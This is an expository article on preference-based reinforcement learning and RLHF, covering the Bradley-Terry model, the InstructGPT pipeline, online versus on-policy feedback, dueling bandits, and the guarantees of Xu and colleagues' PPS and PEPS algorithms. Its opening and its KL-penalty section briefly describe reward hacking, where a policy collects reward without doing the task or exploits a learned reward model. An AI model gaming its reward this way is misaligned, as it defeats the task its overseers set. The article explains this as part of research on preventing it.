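# Online and on-policy preference-based reinforcement learning, and its relation to direct preference alignment

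## Learning a policy from comparisons: the setting

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a form of machine learning in which a system learns from judgements such as "this attempt was better than that one". Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for what the system does. The reward is easy to define for a board game, where it can be based on who wins. It is harder to define for a good summary or a tidy table, and a badly designed reward can lead to reward hacking, where the system collects the reward without doing the task. People who can't write a scoring formula can usually still say which of two attempts they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used about an hour of such judgements on short video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

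Learning from comparisons is best known today for its use in training language models, and two lines of research are relevant to that use. In the first, which is mostly theoretical, researchers study how much experience and how many comparisons a learner needs when it keeps producing new behaviour and people keep labelling it. In the second, direct alignment, they train the language model with a loss on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The most prominent direct alignment method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. The two lines share most of their formal setting but sometimes use different terms.

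### Episodes, policies and a reward nobody sees

The usual mathematical model of a task with several steps is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a number of steps $H$ (the horizon), a rule for choosing the starting state, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its record $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$ is a trajectory. A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action, $r(\tau)$ is the sum of these numbers along the trajectory, and the value $J(\pi)$ is the average of $r(\tau)$ when $\pi$ chooses the actions. The best policy has the highest value.

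Language models fit this setting, though a little artificially. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) takes the prompt as the starting state and each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The state at any point is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Transitions are deterministic, since the next state is the old one with the new token added. A trajectory is a prompt with its complete response.

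PbRL keeps this setup but hides $r$ from the learner. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the learner can submit two trajectories and gets back a partly random answer that depends on their total rewards. The reward still determines which policy is best. People can also compare single actions or single states, but *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes trajectory comparisons as the most common kind, because an expert can look at a whole attempt and its result. Comparing actions would require the expert to foresee where each one leads. However, a trajectory comparison does not identify which step made the winning trajectory better.

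### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn anything from the answers, one needs an assumption about how they depend on the reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

$$\Pr[A \succ B] = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If A and B have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to prefer either. If A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, the judge prefers A with probability $3/(3+1)$, or 75%. If the gap is twice as large, the probability is 90%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's estimated chance of winning.

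The curve flattens quickly. A gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, so distinguishing them requires estimating a probability to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes many comparisons. This is why sample guarantees in the field include a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Xie and colleagues call this factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and report that it appears in their own guarantee and all earlier ones for that model. Human judges also make careless mistakes, even in obvious cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

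Some noise in a judge's answers is useful because it carries information about the size of reward gaps. Suppose an infallible judge ranks trajectory A above B and B above C. One policy always produces B, and another produces A or C with equal chance. The better policy depends on whether the reward gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, but an infallible judge would give the same answers either way. If a Bradley-Terry judge instead prefers A to B 75% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, so the policy that always produces B is better. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that data from a judge who always picks the higher reward can leave the best policy undetermined. The same is true if the learner does not know the link function (the curve $\sigma$ that turns reward gaps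 into probabilities), even when there are only two candidates for it.

Any model of this type excludes circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Some researchers therefore drop the hidden reward and look for a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Most work on both lines keeps the hidden reward.

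### Why comparisons leave the reward adrift

Adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory changes no comparison, because only differences in reward enter the formula. Preferences therefore determine rewards at best up to an additive constant. For language models, the constant can differ for each prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Practitioners choose the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to have mean zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, sets the constant so that human-written answers score zero on average.

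The shift does no harm to the goal: every policy gains the same 10, so the best one stays the best. It does harm the standard methods. Value iteration and Q-learning both work with the quantity $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

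Value iteration solves this equation backwards from the last step. After each action, Q-learning moves an estimate of the left side towards an observed value of the right side. Both need a numerical value for $r(s,a)$, which comparisons do not supply. Xu and colleagues point out that no unbiased estimate of $Q$ exists, because any offset in the rewards produces the same preferences. Comparisons also concern the sum of rewards over a trajectory, so even if they reveal that one two-step trajectory is worth $\ln 3$ more than another, they may not reveal which step accounts for the difference.

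Wang and colleagues show how to convert preferences into rewards that a standard RL algorithm can use. They fix one trajectory $\tau_0$ and have the judge compare others with it, several times each. If $\tau$ wins 75% of the time, inverting the logistic link function gives $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0) = \ln 3$. Measuring rewards relative to $\tau_0$ fixes the additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined. A standard algorithm can then use the result as its reward, provided that it tolerates small errors and accepts one reward per trajectory (or that the judge compares single state-action pairs). The method also requires a known link function whose slope never gets too close to zero. Xu and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that traditional algorithms are generally not applicable to PbRL is right for algorithms used without this conversion, but under these conditions preference feedback requires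 much less new machinery than their paper suggests.

### Counting the cost

Theorists measure a learner's progress in two main ways. Regret is the reward lost along the way. If the learner plays policy $\pi_t$ in episode $t$, its regret after $T$ episodes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_t)\big),$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy. A good bound grows more slowly than $T$. If regret is $10\sqrt{T}$, for example, the average loss per episode is 0.1 after ten thousand episodes and 0.01 after a million.

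Sample complexity is the number of samples the learner needs before it can, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. (Theorists call this kind of guarantee PAC, for "probably approximately correct".) It doesn't measure performance during learning, so it suits a training run, where only the final policy matters. Regret suits a system that serves real users while it learns, because every bad episode affects someone. A regret bound also yields a sample bound, because a policy picked uniformly at random from those played has an expected shortfall equal to the average regret. If regret after $T$ episodes is $10\sqrt{T}$, an expected shortfall of $\varepsilon$ takes $100/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

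In PbRL, "samples" can mean either steps in the environment or comparisons. Xu and colleagues count the two separately, since a comparison takes a human worker and is often more expensive than a step. Wang and colleagues do the same, calling the two counts sample complexity and query complexity. They object to asking the judge about every trajectory because human workload then grows in proportion to the learner's experience, and training stops at each iteration to wait for people. The two counts can be far apart. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people labelled less than 1% of the learner's experience. They answered a query in 3 to 5 seconds and worked for between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task, on tasks where the learner may need thousands of hours of experience.

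### The standard pipeline for language models

PbRL for language models is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later work treats the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* as canonical. The recipe starts from a pretrained model and has three steps.

1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them (about 13,000 training prompts). The result is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
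2. Contractors rank between 4 and 9 sampled responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, which is Bradley-Terry fitted by maximum likelihood.
3. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, samples responses from the current model, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards those that score well, in cautious steps. No human labels enter here.

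The labels in the second step are noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as two independent Bradley-Terry judges would if every pair had a reward gap of 1.6.

In the third step the model does not maximise the learned reward alone. Apart from an optional term that preserves skills from pretraining, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

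averaged over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the policy has made twenty times as likely as it was under the reference carries a penalty of $0.1 \ln 20 \approx 0.3$, and its reward has to justify that. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect fit to finite data. A policy that pushes hard enough will find responses that score well and that people dislike.

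PPO here runs in what the InstructGPT paper calls a bandit environment. The model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. This is a contextual bandit, an MDP with $H = 1$, in which the prompt is the context and the whole response is one action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, argue that this simplification is justified because the transitions are deterministic, so choosing tokens one by one amounts to choosing a sequence. The simplification obscures the size of the action space, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Much of the theory for language models uses the bandit view, but Xie and colleagues prefer the multi-step view, which also covers tasks with unknown deterministic dynamics.

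### What "online" means

In this pipeline people may label responses only once, before PPO begins, but the policy keeps generating new responses throughout. Authors differ on whether that counts as online learning. Song and colleagues count methods as "online" if they sample new responses and score them with a reward model fitted to a fixed dataset. They stress that the KL penalty above is an average over the policy's own responses, so computing it requires sampling them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use the word in the same way. The online and offline methods they compare start from one preference dataset and differ in where the responses come from. Xie and colleagues call the same pipeline *offline* RLHF because it gathers no labels beyond the initial set. They reserve "online" for a protocol in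 which, at every round, the current policy produces two responses, a human or an AI judge labels them, the pair joins the dataset, and the policy updates.

A fixed reward model can score any number of new responses, but it has learned only from the old comparisons. Tang and colleagues therefore argue that an advantage for online methods is not obvious in RLHF, because going online does not give access to the true reward as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. New labels can correct the reward model where the policy's responses have moved away from the existing data. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and policy together, collecting labels throughout, and found that online feedback improved performance and stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The InstructGPT pipeline can also collect new labels by repeating steps 2 and 3, though most of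 its comparisons came from the supervised models.

*Online feedback* is the collection of new preference labels during training, on behaviour the learner has just produced. *On-policy sampling* is training on responses drawn from the current policy, whether or not they get new labels. *BPO* (2024) applies both terms to the samples. It calls a method online if its data come from intermediate versions of the model, and on-policy only if they always come from the version currently in training. A batch that the model generated a thousand updates ago is online in this sense but no longer on-policy.

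The judge can be a language model instead of a person. In online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, the current model produces two responses and a second model picks the better one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) attributes this substitution to the prohibitive cost of human labels. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes the change from earlier AI feedback as a move to iterative learning on the policy's own responses. These labels are new, but their quality is limited by the quality of the judge.

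Even with fresh labels, the learner may sample from its current policy without any mechanism for finding informative responses. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration. The learner can instead choose its queries, or use a training objective that steers the policy toward informative responses. Christiano and colleagues provided an early example of choosing queries. They trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which those models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and it made performance worse on some tasks.

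| Case | Where the responses come from | Where the labels come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | A dataset collected in advance | The same dataset | DPO in its original form |
| Fresh samples, fixed reward model | The current policy | A reward model fitted to old comparisons | Reward model, then PPO: "online" for Song and colleagues, "offline" for Xie and colleagues |
| Fresh samples, fresh labels | The current policy | A human or AI judge, during training | Online AI feedback |
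| Actively chosen queries | A search for informative prompts or responses | A human or AI judge, during training | Pairs picked by disagreement, in Christiano and colleagues |

Other terms are also used inconsistently. Song and colleagues use "hybrid" for combining offline preference data with either new labels or new unlabelled samples. Xie and colleagues use it for online feedback with guarantees that hold only if the initial model already assigns reasonable probability to good responses. Abdelkareem and colleagues apply "offline" to methods that keep interacting with the environment and reuse past experience from a buffer, which most researchers would call off-policy.

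### Which papers make up the online theory

Xie and colleagues review ten earlier papers on the theory of PbRL with online feedback and fault each on one of two grounds. Seven, they write, make unrealistic modelling assumptions because they do not allow general function approximation: Xu and colleagues (2020), Novoseller and colleagues (2020), Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), Wu and Sun (2023), Zhan and colleagues (2023), Du and colleagues (2024) and Das and colleagues (2024). Function approximation means representing rewards, dynamics or policies by a formula with adjustable parameters, whereas a tabular method keeps a separate entry for every state. By their account, the seven papers cover either tabular problems or linear ones, in which known features of the state and action enter through a weighted sum, and neither category includes neural networks.

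The other three papers, by Chen and colleagues (2022), Wang and colleagues (2023) and Ye and colleagues (2024), allow richer function classes, but Xie and colleagues judge their algorithms computationally inefficient and infeasible to implement faithfully. They object that the exploration step in Ye and colleagues' paper, now titled *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, requires solving a complicated optimisation problem, and that the experiments use a heuristic only loosely related to it.

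This view comes from Xie and colleagues, whose classification favours the alternative they propose, an algorithm called XPO that adds an exploration bonus to DPO. Wang and colleagues, who also propose an alternative, support parts of it. They too describe the papers of Xu, Novoseller, Pacchiano and Zhan as tabular or linear, and find the algorithm of Chen and colleagues inefficient even for small tabular problems. But they would be unlikely to accept the verdict on their own work, since they reduce PbRL to standard reinforcement learning and claim efficient computation for some tabular and linear cases. Ye and colleagues classify the literature differently, by whether a paper assumes a hidden reward or allows arbitrary preferences. Feasibility is also a matter of degree. Xie and colleagues concede that XPO's own objective is non-convex, so training is not guaranteed to find its minimum, and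 they expect the problem to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is the regime they care about most.

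## From dueling bandits to the first finite-time guarantee: Xu et al. (2020)

The theory of learning online from comparisons began with the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner looks for the best of $K$ options by comparing them in pairs. It is PbRL with a single state and a single step. Yue, Broder and colleagues introduced the problem in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* with the example of a company that installs a search engine for a new customer and has to pick one of several ready-made ranking methods. Users won't score a page of results between 0 and 1, but if the engine mixes the results of two methods on one page, their clicks show which method they prefer.

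### Finding a winner by duels

The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. In each round the learner picks two arms, and arm $i$ beats arm $j$ with a fixed but unknown probability $\tfrac12 + \Delta_{ij}$. Since there are no rewards to observe, Yue and colleagues define regret using the margins $\Delta_{ij}$. The regret of a round is the sum of the best arm's margins over the two chosen arms. It is zero only when the learner picks the best arm twice, which gives the learner no information.

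The number of duels needed to tell which of two arms is better grows as $1/\Delta^2$, so a margin of 0.05 takes on the order of 400 duels and a margin of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000. Yue and colleagues' algorithm, Interleaved Filter, plays a current champion against every remaining arm in turn. It drops an arm once the champion's lead over it is statistically clear, and replaces the champion when another arm has a clear lead over it. The expected regret over $T$ rounds is of order $K \log T / \Delta_{12}$, where $\Delta_{12}$ is the margin between the two best arms, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

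The analysis relies on two regularity conditions. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time, the larger of the two figures. The stochastic triangle inequality (STI) limits A's margin over C, measured from 50%, to the sum of the other two margins. Those are 10 and 20 percentage points, so A can beat C at most 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions and gives 78% in this example.

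The best arm is usually defined as the Condorcet winner, the arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) assumes only that such an arm exists, and distinguishes it from the Borda winner, the arm with the highest average win rate. If A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B beats C 90% of the time, then A is the Condorcet winner but B has the higher average. A Condorcet winner may not exist, so *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) looks for the arm that beats the most others.

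Some dueling algorithms aim for a PAC guarantee instead of low regret. With probability at least $1-\delta$, they return an arm that no other arm beats by more than $\varepsilon$. OPT-Maximize does this in about $K\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ duels, but it requires SST and a value of $\varepsilon$ fixed in advance. Yue and Joachims designed another, Beat-the-Mean, for preferences that can violate strong transitivity (*Beat the Mean Bandit*). *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes how it works. The algorithm takes the arm with the fewest duels so far, pairs it with a random surviving arm, and eliminates an arm once another has a significantly higher win rate. It can run on any budget and doesn't need a target accuracy.

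Applying this to PbRL by treating every policy as an arm is impractical, because the number of comparisons OPT-Maximize needs is proportional to the number of arms. A problem with 20 states and 4 actions, in which each state belongs to one step of the episode, has $4^{20}$ deterministic policies, about a trillion. Any workable method has to use the fact that policies share states and actions.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

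Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, exploit it by estimating the hidden reward of each state-action pair. Their algorithm, DPS, keeps a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities and another over possible rewards. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a complete guess at the environment, transitions and rewards included, from the two distributions, and compute the best policy for that guess by value iteration. Then repeat with a fresh draw, which gives two policies.
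2. Run each policy for one episode and ask the judge which trajectory is better.
3. Update both distributions.

The guess supplies the numerical rewards that value iteration needs. Acting on a random draw from current beliefs is called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling. The draws differ widely when the beliefs are vague, so the learner tries many policies. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more similar and the learner tries fewer policies. The technique of drawing twice and comparing the results comes from Self-Sparring, a dueling bandit algorithm in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2017).

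The learner updates its transition estimates by counting. If an action has led to state $s'$ in three of four tries, and the prior counts as one earlier visit to each of two possible next states, the estimated probability of reaching $s'$ is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$. Rewards are harder to estimate because the learner has to work out which steps made a trajectory preferred, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

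Novoseller and colleagues treat credit assignment as a regression. They describe each trajectory by how often it visits each state-action pair and let $x_i$ be the difference between the two count vectors in round $i$. The label $y_i$ is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, depending on which trajectory wins. They assume a linear link in place of the logistic one, so that the average label is proportional to the reward gap. The reward estimate is then the ridge regression

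$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top,$$

and DPS draws its guesses from a normal distribution centred on $\hat r$, with a covariance proportional to $M^{-1}$.

A small example shows how the regression assigns credit. Two trajectories differ in two steps, where the winner contains the pairs $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the loser contains $b_1$ and $b_2$. With $\lambda = 1$, this single comparison gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ a reward of 0.1 each and $b_1$ and $b_2$ a reward of $-0.1$ each, since nothing distinguishes the two steps. In a second comparison, the trajectories differ only in the first step, and the one with $a_1$ beats the one with $b_1$. The estimate for $a_1$ then rises to 0.18 and the estimate for $a_2$ falls to 0.05, so the first step now accounts for most of the original win.

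For this version of DPS, Novoseller and colleagues prove that regret after $T$ steps in the environment grows asymptotically as

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are now the numbers of states and actions. They call it the first regret guarantee for PbRL. (It is a Bayesian guarantee, an average over environments drawn from the prior, and it carries a small failure probability from the regression.) The proof first shows that the sampled policies converge to the best one. A state-action pair that DPS neglects keeps a wide reward distribution, so sooner or later a draw makes it look attractive and DPS tries it. The rest of the proof relates regret to information. The ratio between the squared regret of a round and the information that the round yields about the best policy ends up no larger than $SA/2$. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is only so much information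 to gain, which limits the total regret.

Xu and colleagues have three complaints about this result. Their main objection is that the guarantee is only asymptotic. With 20 states and 4 actions, the rate is about $67\sqrt{T}$, but the theorem doesn't give the number of steps after which it applies. A learner that acted at random for its first billion steps and sensibly afterwards would have the same asymptotic rate. Xu and colleagues add that the estimates behind the rate could take time exponential in the horizon $H$ to converge. They also consider the sampling too slow for problems with more than a few states. (They mistakenly call the method "Double" Posterior Sampling, an error that later papers repeat.)

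The main complaint is fair, and Novoseller and colleagues list finite-time guarantees as future work. They attribute the difficulty to the unknown transitions. If the transitions were known, their bound for one of the two policies, with the other drawn from a fixed distribution, would hold at every $T$. They expect transitions to be the easy part to learn in practice because the learner observes them directly. The other complaints are weaker. Xu and colleagues assert the exponential time without proving it. Novoseller and colleagues also ran DPS on a version of the Mountain Car problem, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, with a 10-by-10 grid of states and episodes of up to 500 steps. There and in two smaller environments, DPS clearly outperformed an older preference-based method and came close to an algorithm that sees the true rewards.

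### Policies that beat each other in a circle

Xu et al. (2020) return to duels and ask when a contest between policies has a winner. They show in Proposition 1 that policies can beat one another in a cycle even when the judge always prefers the trajectory with the higher reward.

In an environment with random outcomes, three policies can beat one another in a cycle. In one example, policy X earns a reward of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, policy Y earns 1, 6 or 8, and policy Z earns 3, 5 or 7. (Dividing the rewards by 10 puts them in the range from 0 to 1 that Xu et al. assume.) Comparing X with Y gives nine equally likely pairs of rewards. X wins five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat Y's 1 and its 9 beats all three of Y's rewards. Y also beats Z with probability 5/9, and Z beats X with probability 5/9, so there is no Condorcet winner. If a learner runs a knockout that compares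 X with Y and then the winner with Z, it will tend to end up with Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it will tend to end up with X.

These three policies all earn 5 on average, so picking any of them does no harm. In the example Xu and colleagues use in their proof, the averages differ, so a wrong choice lowers the average reward. The policy names are descriptive labels.

| Policy | Reward | Mean reward | Average win rate against the other two |
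|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | 36% |
| Safe | always 0.02 | 0.02 | 60% |
| Coin flip | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 54% |

Safe beats long shot 80% of the time, coin flip beats safe 60% of the time, and long shot beats coin flip 52% of the time. Coin flip has the highest mean reward but loses to long shot, which has the second highest. The Copeland rule gives a three-way tie because each policy beats exactly one other, and the Borda winner is the safe policy, whose mean reward is by far the lowest. Xu and colleagues mention the (possibly randomised) von Neumann winner but set it aside because finding one usually means handling exponentially many policies.

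The problem is that even a perfect judge reports only which reward is larger, not by how much. Xu and colleagues give a two-policy example without a preference cycle. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the other always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the mean reward but wins only 10% of comparisons.

### Restoring a winner by assumption

Their remedy is to assume that duels between policies follow mean reward. Let $v_\pi(s)$ be the expected reward from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and let $\phi_s(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the probability, minus one half, that a random trajectory of $\pi_1$ from $s$ beats one of $\pi_2$. Assumption 1 requires a constant $C_0 > 0$ such that, whenever $v_{\pi_1}(s) > v_{\pi_2}(s)$,

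$$\phi_s(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;\ge\; C_0\,\big(v_{\pi_1}(s) - v_{\pi_2}(s)\big).$$

The better policy then wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. The policy with the highest mean reward is the Condorcet winner.

The assumption holds if the judge's probabilities are linear in the reward gap, as in DPS, because the average of a linear function depends only on the average rewards. It also holds if transitions are deterministic and the better trajectory always wins with the same probability above one half, because each deterministic policy then produces a single trajectory.

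Xu and colleagues add that Assumption 1 holds under the Bradley-Terry model. That is right if one applies the model to the values of whole policies, but a judge sees trajectories. Suppose the judge compares trajectories by Bradley-Terry, and take the gamble with mean 0.1 again. Against the policy that always earns 0.01 it now wins

$$0.1\,\sigma(0.99) + 0.9\,\sigma(-0.01) \approx 52.1\%$$

of contests, up from 10% with the perfect judge. Noise has put the right policy ahead. But if the steady policy earns 0.095, the gamble still has the higher mean and wins only 49.98% of the time. The logistic curve flattens, so a rare large win counts for less than its size. Near-ties like this one hardly matter to a learner that tolerates an error of 0.1. With a sharper judge the failures get large, and in the limit of perfect answers the cycle returns.

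Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) later weakened the requirement in *Human-in-the-loop*. They assume only that some policy beats every other policy at least half the time, whether or not it has the highest reward.

### Preference-based Policy Search

Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), the simpler of Xu and colleagues' two algorithms, requires a simulator that the learner can start in any state. It also requires a judge who can compare partial episodes that run from some step $h$ to the end, as well as whole episodes.

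PPS works backwards from the last step of the episode. At that step, it runs a dueling bandit in each possible state, with the actions as arms. To duel action $a$ against action $a'$, it starts the simulator in that state twice, plays one action each time and asks the judge to compare the results. The winner becomes the policy's action for that state. PPS then moves one step earlier, where a duel consists of playing $a$ or $a'$ and continuing with the actions already chosen for the later steps. It repeats this until it reaches the start of the episode.

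This avoids credit assignment. Both trajectories start in the same state and follow the same policy after the first action, so any difference in win rate over many repetitions must come from that action. PPS never estimates a reward. It also replaces one contest among a trillion policies with 20 contests among 4 actions each.

Errors do accumulate over the steps of an episode. Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy that PPS returns, $\pi^\star$ for the best one and $s_0$ for the starting state. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, splits the total shortfall by step:

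$$v_{\pi^\star}(s_0) - v_{\hat\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi^\star}\big[\text{value lost by using } \hat\pi \text{ instead of } \pi^\star \text{ at step } h \text{ only}\big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ continues from step $h+1$ in both cases. If every duel finds an action within $\varepsilon/H$ of the best, the $H$ terms add up to at most $\varepsilon$. Each duel may fail with probability $\delta/S$, so the chance that any of the $S$ duels fails is at most $\delta$.

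The cost follows directly. With OPT-Maximize, a duel among $A$ actions to an accuracy of order $\varepsilon/H$ takes about $A\log(S/\delta)\cdot H^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, and there are $S$ of them:

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^2SA\,\log(S/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{comparisons}.$$

Without constants and logarithms, a problem with $H=5$, $S=20$, $A=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ needs 10,000 comparisons per state, or 200,000 in total. At the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported, one person would need between 167 and 278 hours to solve a problem whose complete solution is a list of 20 actions. The logarithm adds a factor of about 6 for $\delta = 0.05$. The bound also hides a factor of $1/C_0^2$, which is about 19 for a Bradley-Terry judge when transitions are deterministic and reward gaps go up to 1. Together, these two factors raise the total to about 22 million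 comparisons.

Xu and colleagues compare their bound with a lower bound of order $SA/\varepsilon^2$, which is 8,000 comparisons here, so PPS is within a factor of $H^2$ of the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. They take the lower bound from ordinary reinforcement learning and call its translation to the preference setting straightforward, but don't write it out.

### Exploring without a simulator

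Most environments don't let a learner start wherever it wants. A robot that is to compare two actions at the top of the stairs first has to get to the top of the stairs. Xu and colleagues' main algorithm, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), deals with this by inventing a reward. For each target state $s$, again from the last step backwards, it proceeds as follows:

1. Give the agent an artificial reward of 1 for arriving at $s$ and 0 for everything else. The agent can observe this reward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to reach $s$. Xu and colleagues use one called EULER because it has a good regret bound.
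2. Whenever an episode arrives at $s$, play the action that the dueling algorithm wants to test and finish the episode with the actions already chosen for later steps.
3. After two such arrivals, one for each action in the duel, ask the judge to compare the two endings and pass the answer to the dueling algorithm.
4. When the duel or the budget of episodes ends, record the winning action and move to the next state.

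Some states are so hard to reach that waiting for two arrivals there could take arbitrarily long. The proof therefore ignores any state that no policy reaches with probability of at least $\varepsilon/2S$. There are at most $S$ such states, so mistakes in them lower the policy's value by at most $\varepsilon/2$ in total. In the example, the threshold is 0.0025, or one episode in 400. For every other state, EULER's regret bound ensures that the agent arrives at least half as often as it would under the policy most likely to reach that state.

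Xu and colleagues analyse two ways of ending a duel. The first fixes the accuracy at order $\varepsilon/H$ in every state and stops the duel once it reaches that accuracy (Corollary 6, with OPT-Maximize). The second sets no target and uses every arrival at a state until the budget runs out (Corollary 8, with Beat-the-Mean). Duels are then very precise in states the agent reaches easily and rough in remote ones, which is sensible because an error in a remote state seldom matters. The second method uses more comparisons but wastes fewer steps. The table omits constants and logarithms.

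| | Comparisons | Steps in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | $SA/\varepsilon^2$ = 8,000 | $HSA/\varepsilon^2$ = 40,000 |
| PPS, with a simulator | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ = 200,000 | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ = 1 million |
| PEPS, fixed accuracy | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ = 200,000 | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^3 + S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$ = 200 million + 800 million |
| PEPS, no fixed accuracy | $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ = 800,000 | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$ = 4 million + 800 million |

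For a fixed accuracy, the bound on comparisons has the same order without a simulator as with one. The extra work PEPS does is exploring the environment, which requires no human feedback. The comparison bound also matches, up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes in the best bound Xu and colleagues cite for learners that observe the reward, so by this measure hiding the reward makes the problem barely harder.

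Dropping the fixed accuracy in PEPS reduces the number of steps by less than Xu and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare only the leading terms, where the change divides the steps by $H/\varepsilon$ (50 here) and multiplies the comparisons by $S/H$ (4 here). But both versions also include the term $S^4AH^3/\varepsilon$, for learning to reach every state, and at these values it is the largest. The total falls from about 1 billion steps to 804 million, a reduction of a fifth, while the number of comparisons quadruples. The leading term of Corollary 8 exceeds the shared term only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(S^2H)$, or 0.0005, and the shared term's cubed logarithm lowers that threshold further. Judging by the upper bounds, the fixed-accuracy version therefore looks better for most realistic accuracies.

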